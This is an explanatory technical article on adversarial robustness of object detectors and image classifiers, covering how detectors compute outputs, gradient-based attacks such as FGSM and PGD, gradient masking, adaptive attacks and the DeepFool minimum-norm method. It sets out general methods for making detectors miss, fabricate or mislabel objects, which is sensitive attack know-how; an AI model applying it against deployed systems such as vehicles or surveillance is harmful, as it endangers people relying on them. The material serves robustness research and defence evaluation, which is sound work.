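# Adversarial robustness of deep-learning object detectors: gradient-based attacks, DeepFool and defences

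## What does an object detector compute, and how can its gradients be used against it?

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class label such as "person" or "bus" and a confidence score. Self-driving cars, video surveillance and some medical imaging depend on detectors. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately changed to make a model get it wrong. In an image, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in 2013 for image classifiers, which give a whole image a single label. Attacks on detectors came a few years later. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) lists a method from 2017 among the earliest.

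Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct answers under such changes. Ordinary detectors have almost none because of how networks learn. Training uses a procedure to compute how each of the network's internal numbers affects its error. An attacker can apply the same procedure to the pixels to find changes that increase the error.

### From pixels to boxes

Faster R-CNN is a detector that Ren, He and colleagues introduced in 2015 and that attack researchers have used as a target ever since. It first passes an image through the *backbone*, a stack of layers that turns pixels into a coarse grid of feature vectors. One step on this grid corresponds to 16 pixels, so a photograph of 1000 by 600 pixels produces a grid of about 60 by 40 positions. Developers usually train the backbone on image classification first, typically on the ImageNet photo collection, and then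 train the whole detector on pictures with boxes drawn around the objects. The detector therefore starts with a trained classifier inside it and inherits that classifier's weaknesses.

Faster R-CNN places nine reference rectangles, called anchors, at every grid position, one for each combination of three sizes and three shapes, for a total of roughly 20,000. For each anchor, a small sub-network computes an *objectness score*, the estimated probability that the rectangle contains an object of any class rather than background. It also computes four numbers that shift and resize the anchor to fit the object. The horizontal shift is a fraction of the anchor's width, so an error of 0.1 in that number moves the box by about 13 pixels if the anchor is 128 pixels wide.

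Dozens of these candidates will cover the same pedestrian. *Non-maximum suppression* (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, then repeats this with the highest-scoring box left. About 2,000 proposals survive, and the top 300 go on to a second sub-network, which computes a *class score* for every category, plus one for background, and corrects the coordinates again. A last round of NMS and a cut-off on the score produce the final list of detections.

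Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector that proposes regions and then classifies them. One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict classes and boxes in one pass. The original YOLO, described in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), lays a 7-by-7 grid over the image and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all. It is trained to give each box a confidence equal to the probability of an object times the box's overlap with the true box. Multiplying this confidence by a class probability gives the final score. FCOS, another one-stage detector, uses no anchor boxes. According to *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020), at each grid location FCOS predicts the distances to the four sides of a box, along with a "centre-ness" value that lowers the scores of boxes predicted from an object's edge.

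Transformer detectors start from a fixed set of learned "object queries", each of which yields one box or "no object". *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) introduced the first such detector, DETR. Its training matches each true object with exactly one query, so it produces few duplicates and does not need NMS. *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023) reports 100 queries for COCO, a standard benchmark with 80 object classes. DINO (the detector, not the self-supervised vision model of the same name) keeps this scheme and improves how the queries are initialized and trained.

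The families have been converging. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with two output heads. The default head returns at most 300 detections without NMS, while the dense head produces 8,400 candidates that NMS must then filter. For each candidate, the dense head outputs one score per class and four coordinates, with no separate objectness value. When an older attack "on objectness" is applied to a newer detector like this, it therefore acts on the class scores.

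During training a *loss function* L measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. Winter and colleagues split it into the terms that most detectors share:

L = L_class + L_box + L_objectness

The class term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class. A pedestrian adds about 0.1 to the loss if the network gives "person" a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives 0.1. The box term grows with the error z in each coordinate, quadratically for small errors (0.5z² for |z| below 1) and linearly for larger ones (|z| − 0.5). The objectness term has the same logarithmic form as the class term but only two outcomes, object and background. Real detectors weight the terms, and some omit the objectness term. An attacker can target the sum or any single term.

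### How detectors are scored

Attack papers measure damage with the standard detector scores, which all depend on *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels to the right, they share 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. A 50-pixel shift lowers the IoU to 0.33. AP50 counts a box as correct if its IoU with a true box is at least 0.5, which in this example allows a shift of up to 33 pixels.

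*Average precision* (AP) depends on both which boxes are correct and how they are ranked by score. Suppose the test images contain four people and the detector returns five "person" boxes, scored 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. The boxes at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 are correct, and one person has no box. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, counting down from the highest score. At the three correct boxes it is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the missed person counts as zero. The average over the four people is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4 = 0.69, or an AP50 of 69. If an attack pushes the two highest-scoring boxes below the reporting cut-off, the list begins with a false box, the only person found comes second, and AP50 drops to (1/2)/4 = 0.125, or 12.5.

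*Mean average precision* (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. COCO results also average over a range of stricter overlap thresholds, which lowers the scores. So the 78.8 that Ren and colleagues reported in 2015 on PASCAL VOC, an easier benchmark with 20 classes, does not indicate a better detector than the 57.5 that Jocher and colleagues report on COCO for the largest YOLO26. An attack's effect is better measured by the drop from the detector's own clean score on the same images.

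### What the attacker may change, know and want

An attack changes an image x into x′ = x + δ, where δ is the *perturbation*. Without a limit on δ, anyone could defeat a detector by painting the image grey. Researchers therefore limit the size of δ, measured with a norm, to a *perturbation budget* ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of all squared changes.

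The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite order. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels has about 1.2 million values. Changing every value by 8 on the 0–255 scale gives an ℓ∞ norm of 8 and an ℓ2 norm of nearly 8,900, while changing a single value by 200 gives 200 in both. An ℓ∞ budget therefore permits faint changes everywhere, while an ℓ2 budget lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few places. The most common setting in the literature is ℓ∞ with ε = 8, about 3% of the pixel range, which is a conventional, rough stand-in for a change that a person would not notice. Attackers who use printed patches do not apply this limit. They confine the change to one region and do not try to hide it.

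Within the budget, the attacker's problem is

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where y stands for the correct labels and boxes. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer maximises L(x + δ, y) − L(x + δ, y_target), which pushes the output away from the truth and towards the target.

How well an attacker can solve this problem depends on what they know. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the detector, including its architecture, weights and training procedure, and in tests of defences also knows the defence. A *black-box* attacker cannot see inside the detector. They may be able to submit images and read the resulting boxes and scores, or they may compute the perturbation on their own model and hope that it also works on the target detector, which is called a *transfer attack*. *Grey-box* covers cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the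 weights. Definitions vary between papers, so interpreting a "black-box" result requires checking what the attacker had access to.

A classifier can fail only by giving the wrong label, but an attacker can make a detector fail in several ways. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links most of these goals to particular outputs. To make an object vanish, the attacker lowers the objectness scores of the candidate boxes around it. To fabricate an object, the attacker raises scores where there is none. Vanishing seems harder on a dense detector, because the attacker must suppress all of the dozens of candidates around the object, whereas fabrication requires raising only one. To change a label, the attacker reduces the loss for a wrong class. Some attacks shift the boxes without changing the labels, and others maximise the whole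 training loss to cause errors of any kind.

Unlike the other attacks, a delay attack aims to slow the detector and need not reduce its accuracy much. An attacker can alter the image so that the detector proposes many boxes for objects that aren't there. Non-maximum suppression (NMS), which has to compare boxes with one another, then takes too long for real-time use. Detectors without NMS don't have the step that this attack overloads.

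### The gradient of the loss with respect to the image

In training, the backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures, for each weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The training program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and runs backpropagation one layer further, down to the pixels. This gives the *input gradient* ∇ₓL, which has the same shape as the image. An entry of 0.003 means that brightening the corresponding pixel value by one level would raise the loss by about 0.003. Computing the whole array takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

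For small changes the loss is roughly linear in the pixels. With g for the input gradient,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Under an ℓ∞ budget each δᵢ may lie anywhere between −ε and +ε, whatever the others do. The sum is therefore largest when every term is: δᵢ = +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. That is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

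x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of all |gᵢ|. The step uses only the sign of each gᵢ, so a pixel with a tiny gradient changes as much as one with a large gradient. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change. Under an ℓ2 limit, a larger change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others, so the best single step is ε · g/‖g‖₂, which makes the largest changes where the gradient is steepest.

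Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear score, s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, to explain why such faint changes can affect a model's output. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels on a 0–1 scale, and each pixel has a weight of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Changing every pixel by 0.02, about five levels out of 255, in the direction opposite to its weight's sign lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 per pixel, or 2 in total. If a logistic function turns the score into a probability, a drop of 2 can take the probability of "person" from 73% to 27%.

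Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because the contributions mostly cancel. With random signs, the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02, a hundredth of the change the computed pattern causes. This is why a detector can cope with a grainy camera and still fail against a computed pattern fainter than the grain.

In general the shift is ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels, while the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however large the image. The shift grows in proportion to n if m stays fixed, and more slowly if weights shrink as images grow. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. That is a large perturbation, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them. A small neural network for CIFAR-10,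 a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, misclassified 87% of its FGSM examples at ε = 0.1 and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear is too simple for real networks, although designers do favour near-linear units because they train more easily. A network of ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and set negative ones to zero, is exactly linear only inside small regions of the input space, and its slope changes at their borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many such regions, which lay more densely there than in random directions. The linear account would require them to be less dense. Many small contributions can still add up to a large effect, but a gradient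 taken at the original image becomes inaccurate along the way.

### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to recompute the gradient as the image changes. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD), in the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

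Here α is the step size and Π the projection, which returns the image to the allowed set after every step. Under ℓ∞, the projection clips each value to within ε of the original. Suppose a pixel has value 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2, and for simplicity the attack starts at the original image. Four steps in the same direction bring the pixel to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, so clipping returns it to 128. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step lowers the pixel to 126. FGSM would have set it to 128 or 112 in a single step. The method is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss, which increases the loss itself. For other norms, only the step direction and the projection change. Under ℓ2, the step follows the normalised gradient, and the projection shortens δ whenever it is longer than ε.

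PGD's advantage over FGSM is clearest on a network with some resistance to attack. Mądry and colleagues trained such a network for CIFAR-10 on PGD examples at ε = 8. It correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. When they instead trained networks on FGSM examples at large budgets, the networks learned to resist FGSM but had no robustness to PGD.

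To check whether a better search would find much more damaging perturbations, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at different perturbations but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will do significantly better than PGD. This is reasonable for the small images they used, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. A detector's loss adds up terms from many boxes at once, so different runs against a detector may not reach such similar losses.

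Against an undefended detector, such refinements hardly matter. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, ran 20 steps of PGD with ε = 8 and α = 2 on PASCAL VOC. These are the AP50 scores:

| Detector | Clean images | Attack on class term | Attack on box term | Attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD (one-stage) | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
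| Faster R-CNN (two-stage) | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

An attack can target any of the detector's loss terms. Even one that ignores the class term brings Faster R-CNN's AP50 close to zero, partly because a correctly labelled box counts as an error under AP50 if it is badly placed.

FGSM and PGD are *fixed-budget attacks*, which aim to degrade the detector's output as much as possible within a given perturbation limit ε. Minimum-norm attacks such as DeepFool instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the output.

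### Why a weak test flatters a defence

A defence is supposed to hold against every perturbation within the budget, but a test tries only some of them. The accuracy measured under one attack is therefore only an upper limit on the accuracy under the best attack, and a weaker attack gives a looser limit. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can work.

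*Gradient masking* occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the network. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its derivative is zero there, and so is the input gradient of the whole system. FGSM multiplies ε by the sign of this gradient, so it returns the image unchanged. Measured accuracy under attack then equals clean accuracy, which makes the defence look perfect even though the adversarial examples still exist.

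Athalye and colleagues identified three causes of gradient masking and a way around each. Where an operation has no useful derivative, as with rounding, the attacker runs it normally in the forward pass and treats it in the backward pass as if it left its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but works over enough steps. Where the defence adds randomness, the gradient from a single run is mostly noise, so the attacker averages over many runs. Where the defence processes the input in a long loop, gradients can vanish or explode, so the attacker uses a change of variables to avoid differentiating through the loop. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

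They also listed symptoms of masking, which should be impossible if the attack works properly: one-step attacks outperform iterative ones, black-box attacks outperform white-box ones, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed, a larger budget does not raise the success rate, or an unlimited budget still fails on some images. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network shows the healthy pattern. Twenty-step PGD lowered its accuracy more than FGSM did, and attacks transferred from an independently trained copy lowered it less than either. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these symptoms do not cover all cases of masking and are not a conclusive test.

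A defence needs to be tested against an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of that defence. By 2020 nearly all newly published defences had been evaluated this way, but often inadequately. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they took from the main machine-learning conferences, using only known tools and mostly simpler attacks than the defenders had tried. Defenders had commonly reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues held that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That view is now partly out of date, since in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) an AI agent broke 18 of 24 exercise-style defences on its own, though only 9 of 51 in their original research code.

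AARD, a training method for the SSD detector, appeared robust because the attack used to test it took steps that were too large. The method includes a discriminator, an extra network for telling attacked images from clean ones. The original evaluation reported an AP50 of 41.5 under a PGD attack on the class term at ε = 8. According to Li and colleagues, tests of such defences had until then used FGSM, or PGD with a step size equal to the whole budget. With steps of 8, starting from the clean image, each pixel can only be unchanged or at one of the two extremes. Li and colleagues took the released code and trained model, kept the budget at 8 and cut the step size to 2. AP50 fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended SSD. The discriminator had worked only against large changes and failed against several small ones.

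## How does DeepFool find a small perturbation that changes a classification?

FGSM and PGD need someone to choose a budget, and PGD also needs a step size, which is how AARD came to look robust. DeepFool needs neither. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, set out to find the shortest change that gives an image a different label. Their method works on classifiers and computes the length of each step from the network's own scores and gradients. The quantity it estimates is

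Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂ such that label(x + r) ≠ label(x)

The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which a classifier's two highest class scores are equal, so Δ(x) is the distance from the image to the nearest point of that boundary. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) points out that computing this distance exactly is intractable for a deep network. For a linear classifier, the distance has a one-line formula. DeepFool approximates the network by a linear classifier, applies the formula, and repeats.

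### A straight boundary

Take a classifier with two classes and a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, positive for "person" and negative for "background". Adding r to the image changes the score by w·r. To reach the boundary, where the score is zero, r must satisfy w·r = −f(x). Among all perturbations of a given length, the one parallel to w changes the score most, by ‖w‖ times its length. No perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/‖w‖ can therefore reach the boundary, and one of exactly that length does:

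r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

This step meets the boundary at a right angle. In the 10,000-pixel example used earlier to explain FGSM, every weight had size 0.01, so ‖w‖ = 1. A "person" probability of 73% corresponds to a score of about 1, so the distance to the boundary is also about 1. DeepFool covers that distance by changing each pixel by about 0.01. The FGSM step in that example changed each pixel by 0.02, about twice as much as needed to reach the boundary, and lowered the score to about −1.

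### A curved boundary

A network's score is not linear, so a single step usually misses. At the current image xᵢ, DeepFool replaces f with its tangent, f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·r, and moves to the nearest point where the tangent is zero:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

DeepFool recomputes the score and gradient at the new point and continues until the label changes. The perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

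In one dimension, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For example, if f(x) = x² − 2 and the starting point is x = 3, the score is 7 and the slope is 6. The first step leads to 3 − 7/6 = 1.833, and the next two lead to 1.462 and 1.415, close to the boundary at √2, about 1.414. The score falls from 7 to 1.36, 0.14 and 0.002, because the error of the tangent approximation shrinks with the square of the step size. On real image classifiers, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues typically needed fewer than three steps.

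All the points in this example lie slightly above √2, so the label has not changed, and in exact arithmetic it never would. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the total perturbation by 1.02. After three steps, this enlarges the total from −1.585 to −1.617 and moves the point to 1.383, where the score is about −0.09 and the label has changed. The resulting perturbation is about 2% longer than necessary.

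An image has thousands of pixels, so f(x) = 0 is one equation with thousands of unknowns and has infinitely many solutions. At each step, DeepFool picks the solution of the linearised equation that is closest to the current image. Mathematicians knew this version of Newton's method as "normal flow" long before DeepFool.

### Several classes and other norms

With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary with the current one. Write c for the original label and, for each rival k, let wₖ = ∇fₖ(x) − ∇f_c(x) be the difference between the two gradients. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary as

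dₖ = |fₖ(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖wₖ‖

and steps towards the nearest one by dₖ wₖ/‖wₖ‖.

DeepFool moves toward the class with the nearest decision boundary, which may not be the class with the next-highest score. Suppose class B scores 2 points below the current class and its gradient difference has norm 1, while class C scores 3 points below and its gradient difference is (3, 4), which has norm 5. The distances are 2/1 = 2 for B and 3/5 = 0.6 for C. DeepFool moves toward C because C gains on the current class five times as fast as B does per unit of distance. The step is (3/25) × (3, 4) = (0.36, 0.48), which raises C's score relative to the current class by 3 × 0.36 + 4 × 0.48 = 3, exactly the gap.

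DeepFool repeats the comparison after each step, so it may switch to a different rival, and it stops once the label differs from the original. Examining every rival takes two passes through the network per class and step, according to *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022). Three steps therefore take 60 passes for ten classes and 6,000 for a thousand, so implementations usually consider only the highest-scoring rivals.

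The method also works for other norms. For an ℓp norm, the distance becomes |fₖ(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖wₖ‖_q with q = p/(p − 1), and entry j of the step is

rⱼ = (|fₖ(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖wₖ‖_q^q) · |wₖⱼ|^(q−1) · sign(wₖⱼ)

With p = 2 this is the step above. With p = ∞, q is 1 and every pixel changes by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives both this distance and FGSM's step from the same relation between norms. For the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, Polyak and Tremba (2017), in *Solving underdetermined nonlinear equations by Newton-like method*, give the corresponding Newton step, which puts the whole change into the coordinate with the steepest slope. For class C in the example, the three steps are:

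| Norm to minimise | Step | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ℓ2 | (0.36, 0.48) | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| ℓ∞ | (0.43, 0.43) | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

### The original experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested six networks that were typical of their time: two on MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), two on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. They measured a network's robustness as the average of ‖r‖₂/‖x‖₂ over the test images, the length of the perturbation relative to the length of the image itself. For comparison they ran FGSM and the method that Szegedy and colleagues had used in 2013, which solves a series of optimisation problems for each image. The table gives the average relative size of the perturbation and the time per image:

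| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | Szegedy's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 20%, 0.11 s | 100%, 0.02 s | 25%, over 4 s |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 11%, 0.05 s | 39%, 0.01 s | 12%, over 2 s |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 2.3%, 1.1 s | 12%, 0.18 s | 2.4%, over 50 s |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 3.0%, 0.22 s | 13%, 0.05 s | 3.9%, over 7 s |
| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.27%, 0.51 s | 3.5%, 0.05 s | not run |
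| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.19%, 0.80 s | 4.7%, 0.08 s | not run |

The ImageNet times were measured on a modest graphics card and the others on a 2015 laptop. DeepFool's main advantage over Szegedy's method was speed. On Network in Network, the two methods found perturbations of nearly the same size, but DeepFool was at least 45 times faster.

The comparison with FGSM overstates DeepFool's advantage. For FGSM, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used one perturbation size for the whole dataset, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of the images. Most images were therefore changed more than necessary, while DeepFool fitted the size to each image. The researchers also measured perturbations in ℓ2, although FGSM is designed for ℓ∞. When they used ℓ∞ for both methods on the four smaller networks, FGSM's perturbations were 1.9 to 3 times as large as DeepFool's, compared with 3.5 to 5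 times in ℓ2.

For an image with typical pixel values around 120, GoogLeNet's 0.19% amounts to a typical change of about a quarter of one brightness level. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so saving the image could erase much of the perturbation. DeepFool's formulas ignore this rounding and the limits of the pixel range. Brau and colleagues use the same simplification and note that the true minimum perturbation without these constraints cannot be larger than the minimum with them.

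Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also trained the four smaller networks for five more passes over the training set, using only images perturbed by DeepFool. Robustness rose by about 50% for the MNIST networks and about 40% for Network in Network, and test error fell slightly for all four. When they trained on FGSM images instead, test error rose for every network (from 11.5% to 21.2% for Network in Network), and robustness sometimes fell.

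Their explanation was that the FGSM perturbations were too large and could make a "1" start to look like a "7". To check this, they doubled and tripled the DeepFool perturbations before training, and robustness fell. This supports their explanation, but it is evidence against training with oversized perturbations, not against FGSM training in general. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained with FGSM using a different loss function and reported a lower test error on MNIST.

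The gains were also modest in absolute terms. A 40% increase raises the perturbation needed to fool Network in Network from 2.3% to about 3.2% of the image's length. DeepFool both produced the training images and measured the result, so the improvement might have been smaller against a stronger attack.

A further test showed how much a robustness estimate depends on the method used to measure it. Network in Network was trained on FGSM images at a lower learning rate, and its robustness was tracked with both DeepFool and FGSM. DeepFool showed a loss of robustness after the first extra pass. FGSM did not show this loss and overstated the later benefit.

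### Distance and accuracy at a fixed budget

Most evaluations report *robust accuracy*, which *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines as the share of test images for which no perturbation within a given budget causes a wrong label. Distances contain the same information for every budget at once. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the relation as

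robust accuracy at ε = share of images with distance greater than ε

where the distance is to the nearest wrongly classified input. Plotting this share against ε gives a curve that starts at the clean accuracy and falls to zero.

Robust accuracy at a single budget is one point on a curve, and the ranking of two networks can depend on the budget. Suppose the distances of four images are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for one network and 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.2 for another. The robust accuracies are 100% and 50% at ε = 0.3, but 0% and 50% at ε = 0.8. The average distances, 0.55 and 0.60, don't show this difference either, so the whole distribution is worth reporting. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

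A large perturbation budget can also hide differences in robustness between models. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) compares the same network design trained with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, both versions had a robust accuracy of 0%. At a budget of 2, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, was 17.2% with max-pooling and 1.1% without. The paper's own minimum-norm attack, a successor to DeepFool, found median ℓ2 distances of 0.21 with max-pooling and 0.16 without, which revealed the difference without requiring a choice of budget.

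Robust accuracy and the original DeepFool average treat mistakes on clean images differently. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) notes that an image the network already gets wrong needs no perturbation. Robust accuracy counts such an image as a failure. The DeepFool average measures the distance needed to change the predicted label, whether or not that label is correct, so the 42.6% of clean test images that CaffeNet mislabelled still added a positive distance to its average.

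Like accuracy under a single attack, DeepFool's distance is an upper estimate, because a shorter perturbation may exist. A defence that masks gradients can make the estimate far too high, because DeepFool uses the gradient to calculate the direction and length of each step.

The one-sided error matters when researchers use DeepFool to study networks. Mickisch and colleagues tracked the average distance to the decision boundary during training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. For both training and test images, the distance jumped after the first pass over the data and then declined, even while the test error was still falling. Adversarial training considerably reduced the decline. The low distances late in training are solid evidence that the boundary was close, since each one belongs to a working adversarial example. The higher distances early on are less certain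 because DeepFool may have missed closer boundary points, so part of the decline could come from the method of measurement.

### When the steps reach the boundary

The 2015 paper offered no guarantee that DeepFool finds the shortest perturbation. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later proved a more limited result, that under certain conditions the steps converge to some point on the boundary. Their Proposition 1 covers a classifier with two classes and a smooth score. Draw a ball of radius ε around the image, large enough to contain a boundary point. Let ζ be a lower limit on the length of the gradient inside the ball, and β an upper limit on how fast the gradient changes from place to place. The steps converge to the boundary if

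ε < (ζ/β)²

In words, the boundary must be near, and the score must be steep and not too curved on the way there. The proof shows that each step's length is at most β/(2ζ) times the square of the previous step's length, so steps that start short enough shrink rapidly to zero. The proof assumes, without showing it, that the steps stay inside the ball.

The square in the condition appears to be a mistake, because it makes the result depend on the unit of measurement. For the function x² − 2 and a starting point of x = 3, a ball of radius 1.6 contains the boundary, with ζ = 2.8 and β = 2. The limit on the radius is 1.96, so the condition holds. If x is measured in units ten times as large, the radius becomes 0.16 and the limit 0.0196, so the condition fails, although DeepFool takes the same steps. The inequalities in the proof support ε < ζ/β, which does not depend on the unit.

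Polyak and Tremba had already published a condition without this problem. It requires β|f(x₀)| < 2ζ² and a ball large enough to contain the whole path, so there is no need to assume separately that the steps stay inside. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the steps converge from both x = 1.5 and x = 3 but only x = 1.5 satisfies it.

Neither result covers ReLU networks, whose gradients jump at the borders between linear regions. Pinta (2025), in *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations*, proved that the same iteration converges fast for a broad class of functions with kinks if it starts close to the solution and several regularity conditions hold. Nobody has shown that trained networks meet these conditions. Proposition 1 also does not cover the multi-class version, in which the target can change from step to step.

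The steepness requirement matters in practice because DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes. For example, if the score is x² − 2 and DeepFool starts at x = 0.1, where the slope is only 0.2, the first step leads to x = 10.05. The score is positive there, so the label has changed and DeepFool stops. It returns a perturbation of 9.95, although the boundary is only 1.31 from the starting point.

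Even when DeepFool's steps converge, they may not reach the closest boundary point. The shortest perturbation meets a smooth boundary at a right angle. Each DeepFool step is perpendicular to the boundary of a linear approximation, but the approximation changes at each step, so the sum of the steps may not be perpendicular to the real boundary. For example, the score x² + 4y² − 4 has an ellipse as its boundary. From (3, 2), the steps converge to about (1.96, 0.20), which is 2.08 away, while the boundary point (1.72, 0.51) is only 1.96 away. The resulting perturbation is 37 degrees off the perpendicular but only 6% too long, so a large error in angle does not necessarily mean a large error in distance.

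Brau and colleagues proved a limit on the error for a closely related method, which computes the gradient once and searches along that straight line until it meets the boundary. If the image is close enough to a smooth boundary, the distance found is less than about 1.46 times the shortest distance to the boundary. For example, if the method found a distance of 0.30, no perturbation shorter than about 0.205 could change the label. The range in which the limit holds depends on the smallest gradient and the strongest curvature near the boundary. These are hard to determine for a real network, so Brau and colleagues estimated the range by experiment. The limit does not apply to images farther away or to DeepFool itself, which can change direction at each step, and the size of the error in those cases remains unknown.

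## Which methods have improved on DeepFool, and by how much?

Later attacks find shorter perturbations than DeepFool, which lowers the estimated distance to the decision boundary. On ordinary image classifiers, the best of these attacks find perturbations a third to a half as long as DeepFool's. The gain is usually smaller on adversarially trained networks. These results come from classifiers, which have one set of class scores per image. The distances do not carry over directly to detectors, which have a separate set for each of their many candidate boxes.

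### Overshoot and direction

The shortest perturbation that changes a classifier's label ends on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues checked whether DeepFool's perturbations have these two properties. To test the first, they multiplied each perturbation by a factor below 1, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 network. If a perturbation ends on the boundary, even a factor of 0.99 should restore the original label. The share of fooled images dropped sharply only near 0.9, so DeepFool, which stops as soon as the label changes, had overshot the boundary.

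To check the direction, the researchers computed the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its end point. A cosine of 1 means the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. DeepFool averaged 0.89 on LeNet, a small network, but only 0.21 on a Wide ResNet and 0.14 on the ResNet-18. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees. Some of this error may come from the overshoot, since the gradient past the boundary can differ from the gradient on it. However, the cosines were also often far from 1 when the researchers first shortened the perturbations to end on the boundary.

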